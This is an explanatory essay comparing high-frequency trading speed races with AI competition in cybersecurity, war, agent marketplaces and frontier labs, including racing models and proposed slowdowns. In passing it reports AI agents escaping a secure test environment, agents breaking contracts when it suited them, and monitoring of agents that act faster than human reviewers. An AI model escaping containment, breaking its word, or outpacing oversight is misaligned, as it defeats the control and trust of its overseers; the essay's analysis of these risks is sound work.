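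Defenders can also speed up the wrong step. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, a related model from 2026, separates finding flaws from fixing them. Unless attackers' growth stays below both rates, the expected number of exploits has no limit. In one numerical example, AI makes fixing faster, but finding becomes the bottleneck and the defence still fails. With a fixed budget, the best policy in the model is to balance finding and fixing.

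Some defences also last longer than others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models attackers and defenders who both keep improving their AI. Spending on detection loses its value as attackers improve, so defenders have to keep repeating it. Removing a dangerous function from a system protects against that danger however capable attackers become. A bank that spends only on faster detection is in much the same position as a trading firm buying its next cable, but it can leave that part of the race by removing the function. The model's numbers are illustrative, and many functions are too useful to remove.

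Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI is uncertain. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares the effect of one more unit of spending by each side. At first the comparison depends only on how well AI strengthens attack and defence, but once both sides have invested, better attacks also reduce the value of existing defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a different asymmetry, in which defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools without standard ways of checking their quality, while attackers have no such problem. Careful testing slows defenders, the side whose speed does some good.

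### Military decisions

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, described a possible "arms race in speed" like the one in high-frequency trading. Armed forces would automate decisions they would rather leave to people because their opponents had become faster. He quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked what the United States should do if its competitors' machines make bad decisions, but make them faster.

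Bad decisions can win if they are fast enough, just as a sniper with a mediocre trading strategy beats a slower firm with a better one. But speed decides the outcome in war only some of the time. It does when a ship has to shoot down an incoming missile, because firing a second too late is useless. In most of a war, getting a technology first matters less than learning how to use it, as Scharre himself says about tanks and aeroplanes. The opposing sides also see different things, since each tries to hide what it is doing.

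Acting sooner in war can prevent damage or cause it, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) gives arguments for both. Autonomous weapons could make a conventional war move so fast that the losing side, afraid of a quick defeat, turns to nuclear weapons. They could also give a country more time and make nuclear use less likely. Scharre adds that AI could spot a missile launch earlier or more reliably, which would give leaders more time to decide than the few minutes they now have.

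Official policy can add to the pressure. In a January memorandum, the US Department of War (2026) declares that "speed wins" and tells commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI quickly. It asks for the latest commercial AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It does not tell commanders to remove human approval from attacks.

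Trading programs mostly did what their firms wanted, but a military that accepts imperfect alignment for the sake of speed may end up with agents that don't do what it wants. A race between principals can therefore weaken their control over their own agents as well as waste their money.

### When approval takes longer than the winning margin

An owner who insists on approving each action delays the agent by the length of the review. If the review takes longer than the usual winning margin, that owner usually loses to rivals who don't review. The median margin in the London share races was 46 microseconds. Approving an order in one second, without really reading it, would take more than 20,000 times as long.

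The marketplace example shows who pays when agents act without human approval. Suppose a human check takes a minute, and agents without one make mistakes that cost their owners 5 a day each. If all five buyers keep the check, they break even as before. If one drops it, that buyer wins every day and makes 75 a day after costs, so the others have to drop it too or leave. Fast access and mistakes together now cost each buyer 25 a day, and only four buyers remain. They break even again, but together they lose 20 a day to mistakes.

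If the mistakes hurt other people instead, all five buyers stay, and outsiders lose 25 a day. The owners then have no financial reason to want the check back.

In high-frequency trading races, no firm has a person approve each order. People instead set the programs' limits beforehand. But a check can survive competition if everyone has to make it. For example, an American rule requires brokers to apply risk controls to orders before they reach an exchange. According to FINRA's *Market Access*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, the rule effectively prohibited "naked" access, in which a broker let customers send orders without such checks.

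Since the rule covers every broker, none can gain by skipping the checks, though a firm can still gain by running them faster. Hedge funds therefore need checks that are exhaustive without slowing their trading, according to the trade publication Markets Media. The checks that remain are ones machines can do. A rule requiring a person to approve every order would have ended this kind of trading.

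Outside trading, much less is known about how long approval can take before the delay becomes too great a disadvantage. A user whose travel assistant asks them to confirm each hotel booking might occasionally lose a room, but probably not every time. Nobody has published winning margins for such markets that are comparable to those from London, so the claim that competition will drive people out of them is conjecture.

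Approval can also become weaker without disappearing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company whose management had given its programmers a "2x" mandate to speed up. The share of code changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated review took over more of the work. The pressure came from management, not from a rival a few microseconds ahead, so review can suffer even where the first condition doesn't hold.

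*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that a person's approval is worth having only if the time available for the decision is longer than a competent reviewer needs. Otherwise the person should set limits beforehand and let the machine act within them. The paper adds that a reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing. By this standard, trading firms are right to rely on preset limits. Tomašev and colleagues support the same approach for markets of AI agents, because they think real-time human oversight will often be impossible.

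Removing a person from a system can sometimes make it safer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) looks at what happens after a monitoring system flags an AI agent for doing something harmful inside a company. The agent can keep working at machine speed until a person steps in, and a surge of warnings could overwhelm a small team. The paper notes that slow reviews may push companies to let AI systems stop the work themselves. A machine that can only halt another machine requires fairly little trust, and it prevents damage by acting sooner than a person would.

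Since at least the 1980s, warships have had air-defence systems with an automatic mode that can fire without human approval, meant for attacks that come too fast for people to handle. Crews have seldom used that mode in combat, according to Scharre, and there have been accidents with automated weapons, as in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries hit friendly forces. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) predicts that faster fighting will push armed forces to give machines much more control. Scharre thinks machines might outpace human control of whole battles in several decades, but says senior American officers still want people in charge.

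He also gives an example of what they might lose. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more than five. He checked with the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. He had only minutes, but that was enough time to check. If competition over speed had cut those minutes to seconds, his judgement would have come too late.

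### Why AI agents might not race

AI agents can talk to one another, unlike trading programs. In the holiday example of Tomašev and colleagues, two assistants compete for the same accommodation, and one gives it up for a payment that its user can spend on something else. If the five buyers in the marketplace took turns, each would get 20 a day and nobody would need faster access.

Agents might also bind themselves in ways that people can't, because a program can read another program's code and cooperate only if that code contains a matching promise. In the marketplace, a buyer's agent could follow the rule "use ordinary access if the other agents' code contains this same rule, and otherwise race". If all five adopt it, none gains by changing its code, because the others would see the change and race too. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes the theory behind this. Moshe Tennenholtz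 showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

The early versions needed the programs' code to match exactly, so a harmless difference would have ended cooperation. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), later versions let a program cooperate once it can prove that the other will do the same, but they might still be exploitable. Language models can use the idea to some extent. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs for games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma after seeing their opponents' code, and came close to outcomes in which neither side could gain by submitting a different program.

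That is encouraging, but the speed race depends on things that code doesn't reveal. An agent can prove that its program will wait its turn, but not that its owner hasn't rented a faster connection for a second agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* also points out that people might reprogram their agents. And a pact among five buyers doesn't bind a sixth, who could take the bargain every day while the others wait.

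AI agents could also make ordinary contracts with each other. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops ways for agents to write and sign their own contracts, in forms ranging from formal code to plain language. But *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that current agents broke contracts when it suited them and negotiated worse deals than a simple program that made gradual concessions. It concludes that such agreements will need outside enforcement, partly because owners may encourage their agents to cheat. A better agent might keep its word more reliably, but loyalty to its owner would give it a reason to break a contract whenever the owner would profit.

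Another objection is that quality matters more than speed in most of what AI agents do for people. Someone who wants a kitchen rebuilt cares little whether the builder's agent answers in one second or ten. The simulated market partly supports this. When assistants started with the three businesses that best matched each request, two of the models came very close to the best possible result for customers, even though they still tended to accept the first offer.

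This objection is largely right, and it limits the comparison to cases where several agents want the same scarce, underpriced thing. A mispriced flight or the last table at a popular restaurant would qualify, but the kitchen wouldn't. However, competition over quality can have the same structure as competition over speed if only relative quality counts. For example, two assistants that both become better at haggling may end up splitting the same sum as before.

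The comparison is weakest as a guide to the size of the harm when applied to war. The London races cost investors about 0.005 per cent of the value they traded, and the losers could try again a minute later. A mistaken attack can't be undone so easily. The trading evidence therefore supports the claim that competition can push people to act faster than they would like, but it doesn't show how much harm that would do in war.

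Larger stakes could also make agreement more likely. Investors tolerate the trading race partly because each of them loses so little, and governments have far more reason to avoid an accidental war. But larger stakes also make it more dangerous to trust a rival who cheats, because a state that keeps a truce while others break it could lose a war, where a trading firm would lose some revenue.

### Who controls the clock

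The marketplace operator could end the race on its own by collecting requests for a minute and selling the item to the highest bidder. Any agent can answer within a minute, so faster access would be worth almost nothing. The five buyers would bid the price up by nearly 100, and the money would go to the seller. If the operator drew lots instead, the buyers would keep the 100, but owners would have a reason to enter hundreds of agents under different names, much as traders on Arbitrum sent many copies of one transaction.

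The operator could also auction the right to go first. Buyers would then spend less on speed, as in Capponi and Zhu's model, but most of the prize would go to the operator.

A short wait might also fix the first-offer problem without any change to the assistants. In a separate test by Bansal and colleagues, the leading models chose about equally often among three identical businesses shown in one list of search results. If a marketplace held offers for half a minute and then delivered them together, these models might compare them in the same way. Weaker models would be less reliable. One small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third business on the list in 57 per cent of restaurant searches and 67 per cent of contractor searches.

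Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* that aligning agents may not be enough if the market they act in rewards latency races. They think the market's rules deserve as much attention as the agents. They want designers to write these rules in a formal language so that they can prove some properties in advance, such as that a better offer always trades before a worse one. Sniping is harder to rule out this way because it depends on how agents respond to the rules. They discuss batch auctions as one answer, but warn that batching may make prices less continuous. Their paper sets out a position and does not test a design.

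Aldridge makes a related case from the history of markets, citing a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder. Simulated traders who bid at random, but never at a loss, did almost as well together as human traders, so the market's rules must have accounted for most of their performance. Aldridge also observes that companies have published standards for how AI agents use tools, make payments and identify themselves, but that none of these standards specifies which agent gets a scarce item. Somebody will have to choose a rule, and the easiest one to program is first come, first served.

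Marketplaces may not want to end a race they profit from. If the five buyers each pay the operator the 20 a day for faster access, it earns 100 a day, all of which it would lose by batching. American stock exchanges are in a similar position. A marketplace can also batch only the requests it receives itself. If the same hotel room appears on four sites, agents can still race from one site to the next after a price change.

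In software security, the company that makes the software is the closest equivalent to an operator, because it decides when to announce a flaw. It can tell large defenders privately a few days before everyone else so that they have time to prepare. Like a speed bump that delays snipers but lets providers cancel at once, this favours the people whose speed prevents damage. It has no effect on attackers who find a flaw themselves.

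Rival states have no shared regulator to slow them down. Stock markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too violently, and Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have nothing similar. In a later interview, he called a speed limit on warfare an appealing idea but said he did not know how to make one work. Each government can control only the speed of its own systems. It can require human approval wherever a delay would do it little harm, and offer to require it elsewhere if its rivals agree to do the same. The rivals would then need a way to check each other's compliance, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. Even if inspectors could read the drone's software, the next update could change how it behaves.

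## How far the comparison fits companies building AI

MacKenzie has studied both HFT and AI, but he does not compare the two races in his 2026 discussions of AI. His essay on AI never mentions trading. In the Odd Lots interview *How the Speed of a Trade Got Down* (2026), he talked mostly about trading and then briefly about his new research on how far companies should go along a curve of diminishing returns. The hosts, Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway, made the comparison, saying that a company in either industry "can't fall behind", even if each round of spending returns less than the last, because its survival seems to be at stake. The podcast's published summary repeats the comparison without attributing it to anyone.

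Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This means each doubling of resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from $100 billion to $200 billion adds no more than going from $1 billion to $2 billion. MacKenzie cites a Citigroup estimate that the world will invest $7.8 trillion in AI between 2025 and 2030. He thinks companies are investing because they believe the winner takes all, and that they may also hope small improvements will suddenly produce something different in kind, perhaps even "superintelligence".

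In MacKenzie's view, the few billion dollars a year that trading firms can win limit what they invest in speed. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, and a company that expects superintelligence can justify spending almost any sum. In the trading model, firms can already spend more than the prize if several of them overestimate their chances of winning. That mistake is easier to make when nobody knows how big the prize is.

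### Whether returns are still diminishing

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures complicate the idea of ever smaller improvements. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the negative logarithm is taken of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of such numbers over a long text.

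METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). This means the probability that OpenAI's models typically gave to the right next piece of text used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent a year.

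This shows faster progress per year, while diminishing returns are about progress per dollar. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power instead of dates. A rough calculation suggests that spending alone can't explain the acceleration. MacKenzie cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown at least fourfold a year since the early 2010s. If the loss fell with the logarithm of computing power, a sevenfold acceleration would require computing power to grow more than 16,000-fold a year (four to the seventh power), which no company could buy.

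Better methods must therefore have contributed, unless the earlier years were unusually slow. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, makes a good case for both. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model from around March 2026 then combined two years of delayed research, and the company had spare computing power to exploit it. If this is right, part of the steep improvement is catching up and won't last.

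Better methods can save a lot of computing power. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public data and designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by 3.7. The tests were far smaller than a commercial training run, so the exact factors may not carry over. But a curve that is flat for one set of methods can become steep again with another. Traders got a similar jump when they moved from glass fibre to microwaves, though the speed of light limits how much faster their signals can travel.

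The loss figures are also uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The sevenfold figure also depends on how one draws the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. It adds that two broad indexes of what models can do show no matching break in 2026.

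A model can become more useful without a lower loss, because companies train models further after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training rewards its successes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around when "reasoning" models such as o3 arrived, although one of its four measures shows no acceleration.

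The evidence therefore suggests that AI companies are not paying more each year for less progress. It doesn't settle whether each additional dollar spent on one fixed method buys less than the one before, as Altman's formula implies. An arms race can occur either way. In the trading model, firms spend the whole prize whether speed is cheap or expensive, because each firm needs to be faster than its rivals.

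### What the spending buys

Suppose two AI companies can each spend $20 billion on a better model. If only one does, it takes $30 billion of revenue from the other. Both therefore spend the money, as the trading firms do on the faster link. Their revenues end up the same as before, and together they are $40 billion poorer.

In the basic model of the speed race, all of that $40 billion would be wasted. But if the better models are worth an extra $50 billion to customers, society comes out $10 billion ahead, even though the companies do not. If the models also do $25 billion of harm to people who neither build nor use them, society ends up $15 billion behind. The companies have the same reason to spend in all three cases, so their spending is good evidence that relative position matters to them, but not evidence about whether the race is worth having.

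AI companies can charge customers for part of the improvements in their AI, so their combined revenue can grow. The prize in high-frequency trading doesn't grow when every firm gets faster.

An AI company might also be able to use its lead to get further ahead. AI companies already use their models to write code and prepare training data, whereas a faster cable doesn't help engineers design the next one. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training methods as early as 2027. If each model speeds up work on its successor, a small lead could widen, and being first would be worth more than it is in trading, where a lead lasts only until a rival buys the same equipment. So far, the leading companies have stayed close together. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says the American ones are rarely more than a few months apart.

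### Giving up safety for speed

Trading firms compete mainly by spending money, but AI companies can also get ahead by skipping precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Chance sets each team's skill, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

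The result depends on how much the teams mind losing to each other, which the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know each other's skill, the leading team's safety level is its lead in skill over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it were any safer, the second team would prefer to take more risk and overtake it. With an enmity of 0.3 or less, the same lead allows full safety.

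The table shows the chance of disaster in this model when skill ranges from 0 to 1, which means the largest possible advantage in skill is just enough to offset the disadvantage of full safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. More information does too, which surprised the researchers. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can only weigh the average gain from cutting corners, but teams that know they are nearly level have a strong incentive to do it.

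The model assumes that the race ends when one team wins, that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and that safety work only slows a team down, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The last assumption would hold less well if customers refused to buy unreliable AI. The model does show that teams may take large risks even when they would suffer from the disaster themselves. An AI company has even less reason to be cautious if part of the harm falls on outsiders.

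Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's published loss figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", which would raise the risk in the model. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and Pachocki published the figures because he wants companies to adopt shared limits.

### One company waits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. No safety incident prompted the delay, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. OpenAI stopped training in September for a different reason. According to a Fortune headline on the page of *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated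 antitrust laws* (2026), the company was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial among companies so close together. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect, and notes that Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

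Both assessments can be right. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but it hardly changes when the technology arrives. Similarly, a trading firm that gave up its fast link would lose its share of the prize, while investors went on paying the same spread. The comparison fits well here, because in both races a competitor that holds back alone can lose a lot and change little for everyone else.

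The delay can help in ways that the two to three days don't measure. If Anthropic uses the time to make its next model safer, outsiders benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same date. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter for longer than six weeks.

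Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom", but says that a "Race to the Top", in which restraint spreads between companies, can counteract it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practices. Trading firms have no similar incentive to show restraint, because no investor or programmer picks a firm for being slow. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account, and the practices that attract staff may be ones that require little sacrifice.

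Amodei concedes that the strategy also has a drawback. Leading gives Anthropic more influence, but it speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that this draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top. He doesn't consider the tradeoff worthwhile because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate.

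### Agreements to slow down

If a company achieves little by waiting alone, the obvious remedy is for companies to agree to wait together. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the companies on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They allege that the public exchange was part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

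The plaintiffs object to a private pact between the companies to slow down. They don't object if each company decides on its own to slow down or, according to Fortune, if the companies ask the government to regulate them. But their lawsuit cites a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

Customers would have more reason to complain about an AI slowdown than about a truce on trading speed. In the basic trading model, a truce leaves investors' costs unchanged, while an AI slowdown would make subscribers wait longer for better models. The case for slowing down therefore has to rest on benefits to other people, or on protecting the subscribers themselves from a disaster. Competition law exists because companies often claim to be serving the public when they agree to compete less. The plaintiffs' worry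 is therefore reasonable even if a slowdown is a good idea, and it is a reason to have a government set the terms.

Since then the companies have moved towards commitments that each could make separately. Pachocki proposes "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He responded to the proposal on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve.

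He also thinks loss alone would make a poor limit. Lorica reports two of Anthropic's concerns: companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they would use the waiting time to find better training methods. Trading firms similarly turned to faster chips after exchanges made every cable the same length. A cap on computing power would have a similar gap, because better data and designs get more out of the same machines.

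Companies would also need to check on each other. An AI company can't easily hide a data centre that needs its own power station, but outsiders can't see what it is training there. They also can't compare the published loss figures directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic measured them on different texts. It would help more if every leading company gave outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as Amodei proposes, and let them report what they find.

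He also wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. It would bind every American company at once, so none would lose ground to another by obeying. Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version. If applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. That is far more than the six-week delay achieves, because the wait would apply to one model after another.

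Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it seeks an agreement with China. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if only the United States slowed down, it would lose its lead long before it had taken the many years Lifland thinks are needed.
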